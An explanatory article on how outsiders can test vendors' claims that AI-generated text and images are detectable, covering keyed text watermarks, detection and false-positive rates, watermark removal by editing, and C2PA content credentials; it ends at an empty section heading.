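# How outsiders can check a vendor's claim that its AI output is detectable

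## Why a claim of detectability is hard to check from outside

Companies that run generative AI systems often state that their output, such as text, images or audio, can be recognised as AI-generated. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable way and to ensure that others can detect it as AI-generated. About 190 organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, have signed the voluntary EU Code of Practice on how to meet this requirement (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026).

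A claim that AI output is detectable comes from a vendor, the company that runs the AI system or sells the detection tool. The people who have to judge the claim are mostly outsiders (researchers, journalists, regulators and buyers) who have neither the vendor's secret key nor its internal test results. How much they can check depends first on the detection technique.

### Three routes to detectability

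A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the vendor's system places in the content itself while generating it. A detector is a program that checks content for this pattern, and it needs the secret key, the value that determines the pattern. With an ordinary keyed watermark, then, only the vendor and those it grants access can run the check.

Signed metadata is attached to a file rather than embedded in its content. The common format, Content Credentials (also called C2PA, after the industry coalition behind it), records where a file came from and how people or programs changed it. Anthropic attaches such a credential to image files that its Claude models produce, and any C2PA-aware tool can read it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). An outsider can therefore check for the credential without the vendor's help. But the credential is easily lost. Uploads,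 format changes and screenshots can all remove it, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), so a file without one may still come from an AI system.

A style-based detector is a classifier that judges text or images by their features and needs no mark placed in advance. Anyone with access to the classifier can run it without help from the company whose model produced the output. The vendor whose claim needs checking is then the seller of the classifier. Accuracy depends on how much machine writing differs from human writing. Dathathri, See and colleagues point out in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024) that this difference may shrink as models improve. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in 2023 because its accuracy was low.

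The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) adds structural marking and logging to the list. In logging, the vendor keeps a record of generated text and compares later queries with it, so again only whoever holds the record can run the check.

Evidence about one detection method does not carry over to another. Nemecek and colleagues attribute part of the public confusion after Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026 to people who judged watermarks by the poor record of style-based detectors. A watermark detector checks for the trace of one particular key, regardless of whether the text sounds machine-written.

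### How a keyed text watermark works

The easiest scheme to follow is the green–red scheme, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every position it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 tokens or more. The keyed version of the scheme intervenes just before the model picks one:

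1. A pseudorandom function takes the secret key and the last few tokens as input. Its output looks random, but the same key and the same tokens always give the same output.
2. That output splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fixed share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The system adds a constant δ to the score of every green token.
4. The system turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. At the next position it starts again with new lists.

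The effect depends on how freely the model can choose each token. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the share of green tokens would rise from 25% to about 71% if every token were equally likely before the bias. But after "Barack", the model puts nearly all the probability on "Obama", so the bias changes almost nothing. Code, quotations and short factual answers therefore carry a weaker watermark than open-ended prose.

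A detector with the key does not need the model. It rebuilds the lists at each position, counts the green tokens and compares the count with chance. Someone who writes T tokens without the key will hit the green list about γT times, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The z-score expresses the surplus in standard deviations:

z = (green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If the green share is 0.25, a 200-token passage would contain an average of 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector counts 80, that is 30 more than expected, or about 4.9 standard deviations. The p-value is the probability that text written without the key would contain at least that many green tokens. Under the normal approximation, it is about one in two million.

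The normal curve is only an approximation, and here it understates the chance of a false alarm. An exact binomial calculation for the same 80 tokens gives about one in 450,000, more than four times the normal curve's estimate. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, at 200 tokens, the z-test also wrongly flagged more text than its theoretical guarantee allows. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that the z-score understates false alarms, and adds that the binomial test is strictly valid only if the scheme colours each token independently, instead of fixing the exact size of the green list. A carefully specified test can achieve its stated rate. In *VOW* (2026), Luan, Zhang and colleagues used an exact test that counts each repeated combination of tokens only once. They set it to one false alarm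 in 100,000 and got six false alarms in a million unwatermarked texts. An outsider who reads a p-value in a vendor's report therefore needs to know which test produced it.

The p-value is also not the probability that a person wrote the passage. Anthropic describes its check as assigning a probability that Claude generated a text. Getting that probability from a detector's score requires an assumption about what share of the examined text comes from Claude, which will differ between, say, a newspaper archive and a folder of student essays.

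The text watermarks of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI change the source of randomness used to pick each word, whereas the green–red scheme raises the probability of some words. Their designers aimed to keep the average word probabilities unchanged. Google's version, SynthID-Text, has run in its Gemini products since 2024. In the experiments of Dathathri and colleagues, the key and the last four tokens assign every candidate a series of pseudorandom values, each 0 or 1. The system draws candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities and pairs them off in a knockout tournament, in which the higher value wins. The key biases the choice in any single context, but these biases cancel out over many contexts. The detector averages the values over the passage. As Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains, each value is a fair coin toss for text written without the key, so the average is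 near one half. For watermarked text, the average is somewhat higher. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. OpenAI calls its watermark textGrain and began with users in the European Union, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

### Two error rates

The false-positive rate is the share of content not made by the system that the detector wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, a university that checks 10,000 essays written without the system will wrongly flag about 100 of them. The detection rate is the share of content made by the system that the detector flags. It means little unless the vendor also gives the corresponding false-positive rate, because a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

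Raising the detection threshold reduces false positives but misses more watermarked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured this on passages of about 200 tokens with a green share of 0.25. With a weak bias (δ = 1), they detected 73% of watermarked passages at a threshold of z = 4 and only 48% at z = 5. With δ = 2, they detected 99.4% and 98.8%. The error tables for these runs show no false positives, but each run had only about 500 passages, too few to confirm the theoretical rate of three in 100,000 at z = 4.

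Nemecek and colleagues tested the public implementation of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, in the configuration that keeps word probabilities unchanged on average. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they detected 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. On code, detection was barely better than chance. OpenAI says it can detect about 80% of 200-token passages carrying its own watermark at a 1% false-positive target, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

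These numbers can't be used to rank the schemes. The 2023 experiment used a small early model, and Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models, and models further trained on human feedback, tend to concentrate probability on fewer next words, which leaves a watermark less room to influence the choice. The Gemma and Llama tests used a detector that takes a plain average, but Google also distributes a trained detector. Results vary with the bias, threshold, passage length, kind of text and model, several of which the vendor chooses, so an outsider can conclude little from the word "detectable" alone.

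### The secret-key dilemma

If a vendor publishes its key so that everyone can run the detector, anyone can also work out which tokens count towards the mark in a given context. This makes it easier to remove the mark from AI text or to forge it on text that the vendor's model didn't write. Keeping the key secret makes both harder, but then everyone else has to trust the vendor's answer. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with a court case in which a company alleges that somebody used its model without permission and points to its watermark as proof. When the court asks for evidence, the company can demonstrate the detection in full, but this risks exposing the key to a third party who may leak it. If the company refuses, the court has to rely on the company's word.

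A vendor can offer its detector as an online service and keep the key secret, but users may still be able to exploit the detector. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed this arrangement in 2023 and warned that the operator of a public service would have to watch for users who submit many slight variants of the same passage. Luan and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, exact feedback from the detector is enough to construct a text that passes, without any knowledge of the key. An honest outsider also has to submit many queries to measure an error rate, which the vendor may mistake for an attack.

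Researchers have proposed two ways around the dilemma. One is a public-key watermark, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can create. The other is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a vendor show that it ran a secret detector correctly without revealing the detector's key.

### What nobody outside can verify

The need to protect a key explains only part of the secrecy. Nemecek and colleagues wrote *Watermarks Without Verification* in September 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic's announcement had set off a public dispute over whether the watermark damaged code, identified users or was trivial to remove. They list five assurances from Anthropic:

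- readers cannot perceive the watermark;
- it has no practical impact on quality or content;
- it adds no hidden characters and consumes no extra tokens;
- it carries no identifying information;
- it survives light editing, although a complete rewrite removes it.

Google has published matching assurances about its own watermark. The paper concludes that nobody outside Google and Anthropic can currently verify these assurances for either deployment, except for the absence of hidden characters and extra tokens. Outsiders can inspect Claude's text character by character and read token counts from the public interface, and these checks support Anthropic's account.

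SynthID-Text is a published watermarking method, so anyone can test it on an open model, as Nemecek and colleagues did. On 500 prose prompts, switching the watermark on changed the text no more than changing the random seed did. On 364 programming problems, the share of correct programs fell by 3.1 percentage points on Llama and did not measurably change on Gemma. These results are decent evidence against the most prominent complaints about the method, but they don't show which variant Anthropic deploys, how strong it makes the watermark, or whether its system switches the watermark off where the next token is nearly certain. Repeating the experiment on Claude would require pairs of outputs with and without the watermark, which only Anthropic can produce.

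The assurance about identifying information is even harder to check. The published method embeds nothing about the user, but a vendor that gave each customer a separate key could trace a text by checking which key matches. Nemecek and colleagues argue that no external experiment can distinguish separate keys from a single shared one. In their view, only an independent audit of the vendor's key management would settle the question, and no accredited body exists to carry one out.

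They argue that vendors could provide most of the rest but choose not to. A vendor can produce matched outputs by setting a configuration flag. Detectors already compute a score, but the public interface shows only a verdict. Disclosing the watermark variant, its strength and any cut-off would reveal nothing about the key, and the removal methods that work do not depend on those settings. This last point seems right for the settings they name, but it may not extend to every parameter. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the number of preceding tokens fed into the pseudorandom function affects how hard it is for outsiders to reconstruct the lists, so a vendor has a better case for keeping that number secret.

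The assurances may still be true, and the test results on open models mostly agree with them. But only the assurance about editing concerns detectability, while the other four address users' worries. Anthropic says in its announcement that detection works poorly on short samples and improves with length, but it gives no detection rate or false-positive rate.

### Four things an outsider may want to know

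Whether output is detectable involves several questions that need different evidence. The most basic is whether a mark is present, and even this can be hard for an outsider to settle from the text alone. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, looked for a mark in text from Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic states it watermarks. A published test found nothing in any of ten initial configurations. A redesigned test found a shift in word choice, but the model had refused some kinds of prompt more often than others, and the result counted as inconclusive under the rules fixed beforehand.

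Checking a detector's stated error rates requires access to the detector and a large collection of texts whose origin the tester knows. Access is still limited. Anthropic promised a detection interface in August 2026, but Desyatirikov could not use it for the audit. OpenAI is giving researchers access first, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

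A detector might match its stated error rates on thousands of test passages, yet the vendor could still report a false result for a passage at issue in a lawsuit or scandal, because outsiders cannot see how the result is computed. Luan and colleagues treat the detection service as a potential adversary because its operator may have an interest in the outcome. Measuring average performance, however well, cannot rule out a false report in a particular case. That requires some form of proof attached to the individual result.

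Finally, an outsider may want to know whether the vendor marks all the output that its claim covers. Luan and colleagues call this faithful marking and distinguish it from honest detection, since even an honest detector will find nothing in text that the vendor never marked. Checking it typically means sampling output across the vendor's products and comparing the results with what the vendor declared. Gaps can have ordinary causes. OpenAI warns on a help page that a file without any signal may still come from its systems, for instance from an unsupported product, model or export path. Gaps can also depend on the date. Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 support marking from the start, while older models follow later, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Desyatirikov found that on 23 September Anthropic still listed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet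 5 as having no text watermark, but by 8 November it listed both as marked. A correct detector should therefore find no mark in a passage that Sonnet 5 wrote in mid-September.

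## Turning the vendor's statement into a testable claim

The statement "our output is detectable" is almost impossible to refute. Whenever a detector misses a text, the vendor can reply that the text was too short, that somebody had edited it, or that it came from a model without a watermark. To make the claim testable, the vendor has to specify in advance which models, products, settings, content types, lengths and languages the claim covers. The vendor also has to state the detection rate, the false-positive rate, which edits the watermark survives and who may run the check. The claim needs a date too, because vendors keep changing their coverage.

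OpenAI has published enough about textGrain, its text watermark, for a first attempt. Its figure of about 80% at a 1% false-positive target, mentioned above, applies to 200-token passages on psychology, and Rijo reports about 95% for 400-token ones. For the shorter passages, a sentence that can be false would read:

> OpenAI's detector flags at least 75% of the 200-token passages about psychology that OpenAI models write with the watermark switched on, and no more than 1% of similar passages that those models did not write.

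The 75% minimum is a choice that the vendor and the tester have to agree on before the test, because "about 80%" sets no lower limit. The 1% "target" describes how OpenAI set the detector, and the rewritten sentence turns it into a maximum that a test can show was exceeded. If the detector flags only 60% of a large enough sample, the rewritten sentence is false, and OpenAI cannot attribute the result to the text's length or subject.

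### Which output the claim covers

A detection rate applies only to text that carries the watermark. By default, OpenAI adds its text watermark only for eligible users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, in the European Union. Customers who use its models through the programming interface (API) can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. ChatGPT's answer to a user in Chicago therefore normally has no watermark, and the 80% detection rate does not apply to it. If half of the ChatGPT texts in an archive are watermarked, a detector that catches 80% of watermarked texts will find only 40% of the archive's ChatGPT texts. Rijo adds that OpenAI's launch documents do not name the models or explain what makes a user's output eligible.

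Anthropic is more specific about coverage. Anthropic lists 19 Claude models and states that all of them watermark text in its own products, worldwide. The list also covers the same models on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with a restriction for the old Opus 3. A footnote warns that six older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably carry the watermark when a developer changes any of three sampling settings:

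- temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more or less random;
- top_k, which restricts the choice to the k most probable tokens;
- top_p, which restricts it to the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of p.

An outsider who tests an app built on Haiku 4.5 would need to know how the app's developer set these values. Otherwise, a negative result could be due to the settings, a weak detector or a false statement about coverage.

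The name of Google's watermark, SynthID, is ambiguous because it covers a family of methods that several companies run with different keys. Google's *SynthID* documentation explains how any developer can add the text watermark to a model with their own keys. OpenAI uses SynthID for its images and audio, and Anthropic uses a version of it for text. A detector built for one company's text key will not detect text marked with another's, so the claim "This text carries a SynthID watermark" becomes testable once the vendor specifies whose key the detector should use.

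Detectability depends as much on the kind of content as on the model. All three companies warn that the signal is weaker in factual text, and OpenAI and Anthropic say the same of code and short passages. Anthropic notes in its watermark announcement that comments within code can still carry the watermark. According to an OpenAI help page, the EU Code of Practice does not require watermarks in code snippets or in outputs below 200 tokens, about 150 English words. A vendor can therefore comply with the Code of Practice even if many of its everyday chat replies carry no watermark.

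Vendors also use "watermarked" loosely. Anthropic says on its help page that all text from supported models contains embedded watermarks, but it says in its announcement that the watermark does not act where only one continuation is right. These statements can both be true if the first means that the watermarking system is switched on. A vendor claiming that its output is detectable should state that the detector finds a mark, because testers can count detections.

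### Detection rates by subject and language

Psychology seems to be a favourable subject for OpenAI's watermark. According to Rijo, the company said detection was "substantially lower" for content with less flexibility in word choice, such as mathematics.

Detection rates also vary widely by language. OpenAI generated 500 English prompts on diverse topics, translated them into the other 23 official EU languages and measured detection at a 1% false-positive rate. Spanish had the highest rate, 69.0%, and Romanian the lowest, 42.2%. The rate for English was therefore at most 69.0%, well below the 80% for psychology. OpenAI does not give the passage length next to its chart of these results, so length may explain part of the difference from psychology.

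These language figures describe the watermark at its baseline strength. OpenAI can raise the strength for a particular language, and did so in a further test of the languages that had scored below 60%. Its help page does not state which strength the live service uses, so a Romanian regulator cannot tell from it whether 42.2% or some higher figure applies to the text Romanians receive. Tuning for one language does not automatically carry over to others. Li Xiang, first author on OpenAI's technical report, told 樊 (Fan, 2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* that settings tuned on English would need recalibration for Chinese.

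Anthropic's announcement and help page detail which models carry the watermark, but they give no error rates, so readers can't tell how often the detector finds it. A detection rate of either 20% or 95% would be consistent with everything on those two pages.

Google's main publication on its text watermark is the 2024 *Nature* paper by Dathathri and colleagues. According to Anthropic, Google also tried the watermark on part of its live Gemini traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That trial measured whether people liked the answers, not how often a detector recognises them. *Watermark for LLM-Generated Text* (Schneier, 2024) described the method as detectable in text as short as 200 tokens. That description lacks the two error rates, so it has the same weakness as the vendor's slogan.

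Later tests by other groups show how much the missing conditions matter. Nemecek and colleagues detected only 39% of 200-token prose passages at a 1% false-positive rate. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, detected 89% of 200-token answers carrying a watermark from the same family, at a stricter 0.1% rate. They used a different open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and questions that ask for simple explanations, and the set-ups differ in other ways too. Neither result is for Gemini. An outsider who wants to hold Google to a number needs one that Google states for a current Gemini model and Google's own detector.

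According to Google's documentation, whoever deploys its watermark chooses the detector's error rates. The detector has three possible results (watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain), and the operator sets two thresholds that determine how often each appears. A vendor that claims a detection rate for such a detector therefore has to state how it counted the uncertain results. Suppose the detector labels 100 watermarked texts as 60 watermarked, 30 uncertain and 10 not watermarked. It has detected 60% of all 100 texts, but if the vendor leaves out the uncertain ones, it can report 60 out of 70, or 86%.

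### Edits

"Survives light editing" is another phrase that needs a number. OpenAI tested 400-token passages after replacing some of the words with synonyms. According to Fan, the detection rate fell from 92% for the original passages to 66% with 10% of the words changed and 17% with 25% changed. Rijo's headline figure of 17% therefore applies to fairly long passages and one kind of edit. An outsider can't infer from it how often edited 200-token passages would be detected, since those are detected less often even before editing.

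The steep fall is easy to explain in schemes that derive each choice from the preceding tokens. Google's documentation recommends a default window of five tokens, made up of the token in question and the four before it. If an editor changes any of the five, the detector can no longer reconstruct the original choice at that position. If 10% of the tokens are changed at random, about 59% of positions keep an intact window (0.9⁵). At 25%, about 24% do (0.75⁵). A watermark with a shorter window would survive edits better, but Google notes that it would also be harder to detect in unedited text. This calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not reproduce OpenAI's test, since textGrain may use a different window.

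Translation and thorough rewriting weaken a watermark more than scattered synonyms do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledge this, but their help pages don't give a rate. Li told Fan that textGrain is mainly useful against people who copy AI text and pass it on unchanged, and works poorly on carefully reworked text. That claim is much narrower than "detectable" and more useful to a buyer. A newspaper editor might change one word in ten as part of ordinary work, and OpenAI's figures show that about a third of passages already go undetected after that much editing.

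### OpenAI's comparison with SynthID

OpenAI also says that in its own tests, textGrain identified a similar or higher share of watermarked samples compared with SynthID for text. Rijo found no figures for this comparison in the launch documents, so the claim has no stated model, text length or false-positive rate.

Sander and colleagues, who work at Meta and promote a rival watermark of their own, provide some support for the claim. They compared the schemes at equal diversity, meaning that repeated answers to the same prompt varied to the same extent. On 200-token answers at a 0.1% false-positive rate, detection was 89% for both textGrain and SynthID-Text. The researchers then turned on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. The replacement tokens, about a third of the text here,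 carried a weaker signal or none, and detection fell to 67% for textGrain and 50% for SynthID-Text. A textGrain variant that OpenAI designed for speculative decoding raised detection to 84%, but each round of drafting yielded about 5% fewer tokens.

So "similar or higher" holds in this test, which used one open model and one set of questions. But a vendor could measure its detection rate on ordinary generation and then serve customers with speculative decoding, a setting no user can see. The published figure would then be too high for the text customers receive. A good claim therefore includes a statement that the test passages came from the live product.

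Rijo quotes a broader version of the claim, in which textGrain "matched or exceeded the performance of other approaches we tested". The result of that comparison may depend on how heavily someone has edited the text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, analyse a text of n tokens in which the share of positions that still carry the watermark shrinks like n⁻ᵖ, and the chance that the model picks anything other than its most probable token shrinks like n⁻𐞥. A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text.

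For the basic form of textGrain, detection provably becomes reliable in long texts if p + q < 1/2, and no test can work if p + q > 1/2. Gumbel-max, an older scheme in which the key and the preceding tokens fully determine the next one, has a looser condition, 2p + q < 1. With q = 0.4, textGrain therefore tolerates editing below p = 0.1, and Gumbel-max below p = 0.3. These limits apply as texts grow very long, so they don't give a threshold for a 400-token passage, and the comparison does not include SynthID. They are still a reason to ask which other approaches OpenAI tested, and on what edits.

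### How many of the flagged texts come from the system

A teacher or an editor wants to know how likely it is that a flagged text came from the system. Even a fully specified claim does not directly answer this, because the likelihood also depends on how common such texts are among those examined. Suppose a publisher checks 1,000 texts, of which 100 come from the system, with a detector that has an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. It correctly flags 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900, so about 90% of its flags are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 texts come from the system, the same detector correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags about 10, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

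In general, if a share π of the texts comes from the system, the detection rate is d and the false-positive rate is f, then

share of flags that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to a few cases. The rows with 17% use OpenAI's figure for 400-token passages with a quarter of the words replaced.

| Texts from the system, out of 1,000 | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
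|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 1% | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 80% | 1% | 8 | about 10 | 45% |
| 10 | 80% | 0.1% | 8 | about 1 | 89% |
| 100 | 17% | 1% | 17 | 9 | 65% |
| 10 | 17% | 1% | about 2 | about 10 | 15% |

When texts from the system are rare, the false-positive rate matters more than the detection rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024) raised the same concern about an earlier OpenAI watermark, whose low error rate per text could still cause problems across large volumes. The third row requires a higher threshold, which usually lowers the detection rate, but some vendors do report at this stricter level. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2026) gives detection rates of 91% to 95% at a 0.1% false-positive rate for the company's own watermark. Before comparing this with OpenAI's 80% at 1%, an outsider should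 check that the passages were of similar length and kind.

### What a found mark and a missing mark mean

A correct positive result shows that the vendor's system probably processed the text, but not who wrote it. If someone writes an article in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, Claude generates every English word and, as Anthropic confirms, the translation carries a watermark. The ideas, reporting and original wording are still the human author's. A person may also have inserted a long AI passage into an otherwise human text. OpenAI says that its detector cannot measure how much its tools contributed, and that a mark does not settle authorship, ownership or legal responsibility. The result also does not identify the user or the prompt.

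Lightly proofread text, unlike translated text, usually goes undetected. Anthropic explains that when Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation of a human text, the mark can exist only in those corrections, which may be too few for the detector to pick up. A school that treats every positive as cheating would punish a pupil who had an essay translated and overlook one who had it corrected. The detector would not show the school what either pupil had done.

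Text may be AI-written even if the detector finds no watermark. Another company's model may have written it, with a different key or no watermark. The vendor's own model may have written it where the claim doesn't apply, for instance in ChatGPT in the United States or for an API customer who never switched the watermark on. The text may be too short for detection, or somebody may have edited it. The detector also misses some marked text that meets every condition of the claim. At OpenAI's rate for 200-token passages on psychology, it misses about one in five.

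A negative result is stronger evidence when the detection rate is higher. In the example with 100 system texts out of 1,000, the detector leaves 911 texts unflagged, and 20 of these come from the system. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a text comes from the system from 10% to about 2%. At the 17% detection rate for edited passages, the publisher learns almost nothing from a negative result, because 83 of the 974 unflagged texts, or 8.5%, come from the system. OpenAI likewise draws no definite conclusion when its public verification tool finds neither metadata nor a watermark in an image.

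### A claim sheet for OpenAI's text watermark

The sheet below lists the parts of a testable claim for textGrain. "Blank" means that neither OpenAI's help page nor the accounts by Rijo and Fan give a value. An outsider can look for the missing values in OpenAI's technical report, then ask the company for any that remain. The same rows work for other vendors. A sheet filled in from Anthropic's two pages would have more detail on models and settings, but every error-rate row would be blank.

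| Item | What OpenAI claims | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Launch on 5 October 2026, with the EU rollout over the following weeks | Rijo |
| Products and regions | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible EU users; API worldwide if the customer switches it on; coverage on Microsoft's Azure varies | OpenAI, Rijo |
| Models | API: listed in the customer's settings. ChatGPT and Codex: blank | OpenAI, Rijo |
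| Sampling settings and speculative decoding | Blank | |
| Kind of content | Weaker in mathematics, factual answers, reproduced text and code; rates blank | OpenAI, Rijo |
| Minimum length | Blank; "short passages" are usually unreliable | OpenAI |
| False-positive rate | Target: 1%. Measured rate, and the texts used to measure it: blank | Rijo |
| Detection rate, unedited | Psychology: about 80% at 200 tokens, about 95% at 400 | Rijo |
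| Detection rate by language | From 42.2% (Romanian) to 69.0% (Spanish) at baseline strength; passage length and strength in live use blank | OpenAI |
| Detection rate after edits | 400 tokens: 92% unedited, 66% with 10% synonyms, 17% with 25%. Paraphrase and translation: blank | Fan |
| Comparison with SynthID | Similar or higher detection; figures and conditions blank | OpenAI |
| Meaning of a positive | An OpenAI tool probably processed the text, to an unknown extent | OpenAI |
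| Meaning of a negative | The detector found no watermark; an OpenAI tool may still have processed the text | OpenAI |
| Who may run the check | Approved research, academic and similar institutions that study text provenance | OpenAI |

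## Checking signed metadata in files

Checking Content Credentials requires only the file and a validator, a program that reads the credential and tests its signature. Free validators include the Content Credentials Verify website and c2patool, a command-line program. This method avoids the secret-key dilemma because the vendor signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but can't use that key to forge a new one.

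More files will probably carry such credentials in future. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice commit to using digitally signed and time-stamped metadata, and IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that C2PA is the only technology that fits this description.

### What a credential contains

The signed record inside a credential is called a manifest. According to the format's technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the vendor's software builds one as follows:

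1. It writes assertions, which are individual statements about the file. One of them lists actions, such as the file's creation by an AI model. Another may contain a thumbnail.
2. It computes a hash of the file and stores it as a further assertion. A hash is a short value that changes if any of the bytes it covers change, so it ties the manifest to this particular file.
3. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in a record called the claim, and signs the claim with the vendor's private key.
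4. It adds the vendor's certificate, which links the public key to the vendor's name, along with the certificates of any intermediate authorities that vouch for it. This chain leads to a root authority, which the validator has to know already from a trust list.
5. It can ask a time-stamping authority to sign the current time. The time stamp is later evidence that the signature existed before the certificate expired.

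If somebody edits the file in a program that supports the format, the program adds a new manifest and normally keeps the old one. A file can therefore carry a history of several steps, each with its own signer.

### What a validator does

The validator recomputes the hashes, tests the signature, follows the certificate chain and compares the dates. C2PA grades manifests as well-formed, valid or trusted. A well-formed manifest follows the rules of the format. A valid manifest also has a matching signature and a certificate that was in date, and the validator has found no record of revocation. A trusted manifest is a valid one whose certificate chain leads to an authority on the validator's trust list.

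The difference between "valid" and "trusted" matters because anyone can make a certificate with any name on it. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the company's checking service reports an OpenAI credential as detected if the manifest names OpenAI as issuer, records AI generation and is either valid or trusted. An outsider should look for "trusted" in the detailed result, since otherwise no listed authority has vouched for the issuer's name.

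The table gives the most common problems, with the codes that a validator prints.

| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| No manifest | The file never had a credential, or something removed it |
| `assertion.dataHash.mismatch` | The file does not match the signed hash: somebody changed it, or the validator found the wrong manifest |
| `assertion.hashedURI.mismatch` | A statement in the manifest differs from the one the vendor signed |
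| `claimSignature.mismatch` | The signature does not fit the claim |
| `signingCredential.untrusted` | The certificate does not lead to an authority on this validator's lists |
| `signingCredential.ocsp.revoked` | The issuer has withdrawn the certificate |
| `claimSignature.outsideValidity` | The certificate was not in date at signing, or it has since expired and no usable time stamp shows when the signing took place |
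| `signingCredential.ocsp.skipped` | The validator did not ask online whether the issuer had withdrawn the certificate (a notice, not a failure) |

A file can fail validation even if nobody has tampered with it. An image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025, but the unchanged file failed a year later. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* to show that credentials can expire while the law still requires some records to be kept. US election records, for example, must be kept for 22 months.

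Validators also give conflicting results. Golaszewski and colleagues found images that one widely used tool marked as valid and another as invalid, and tools that differed on whether an image was AI-generated. One possible cause is that validators use different trust lists. C2PA froze its interim list on 1 January 2026 in favour of an official one. The Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative develops open-source tools for the format, and its *Trust lists* describes the Verify website as still using the interim list. A new signer on the official list could therefore appear as unknown on that website. A careful tester uses two validators and records the version and trust list of each.

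### What a valid signature proves

A trusted manifest on an unchanged file shows that this signer made these statements about this file. C2PA's trust model covers only the signer's identity and leaves readers to decide whether the statements are true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, also warns that validated provenance does not prove that content is true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signature does not reveal steps that nobody recorded.

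In a credential, an AI vendor usually states that its system made or processed the file. The vendor has little reason to lie about this, but readers can misunderstand it. Anthropic says that a file can carry a Claude mark even if someone only asked Claude to convert it. A photographer who has Claude convert a genuine picture could therefore end up with a file that a hasty reader mistakes for an AI image.

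The signature may not cover the whole file. The format allows some bytes to be excluded from the hash, for instance so that somebody can later delete a location for privacy. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the GPS position in an excluded range. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the position in one picture, and a validator displayed the false location without warning. They also found that somebody can replace a time stamp undetected, so the displayed date may not be the original one.

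A missing credential proves nothing about a file's origin, and a credential that is present may be a replacement, because someone can remove the original and add another.

These weaknesses matter most when a file's origin is unknown. A tester who generates the files knows where they came from and can compare each credential with the facts. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence, but a tester can still use it to check whether a vendor attaches the credentials it promises.

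### Who decides which signers are trusted

C2PA maintains the official trust list and runs the conformance programme that controls access to signing certificates. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes three kinds of participant: products that create credentials, products that validate them, and certificate authorities. An applicant signs a legal agreement and submits documents, including a description of how its product generates and protects its keys. Products that C2PA accepts appear on a public list and can get a certificate from a listed authority. According to C2PA (2025), any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets the coalition's certificate policy can join the trust list.

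A product's certificate states one of two assurance levels, which indicate how well the product protects the signing process. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

The programme is weaker than an independent audit. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that applicants initially asserted their own compliance, because audits were complex and the organisers wanted to launch quickly. A year later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification still relied largely on self-reporting, and that nobody examined a product's source code or how it worked. They also found that the programme sets no security requirements for validators.

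The vendors also help to run C2PA, the body that lists them. Google, Meta and Microsoft sit on its steering committee, and OpenAI says it has joined too. Outsiders don't have to accept the committee's choices, though. C2PA recommends that validators let users add their own signers and authorities, so a newsroom could, for example, trust its own photographers' certificates.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

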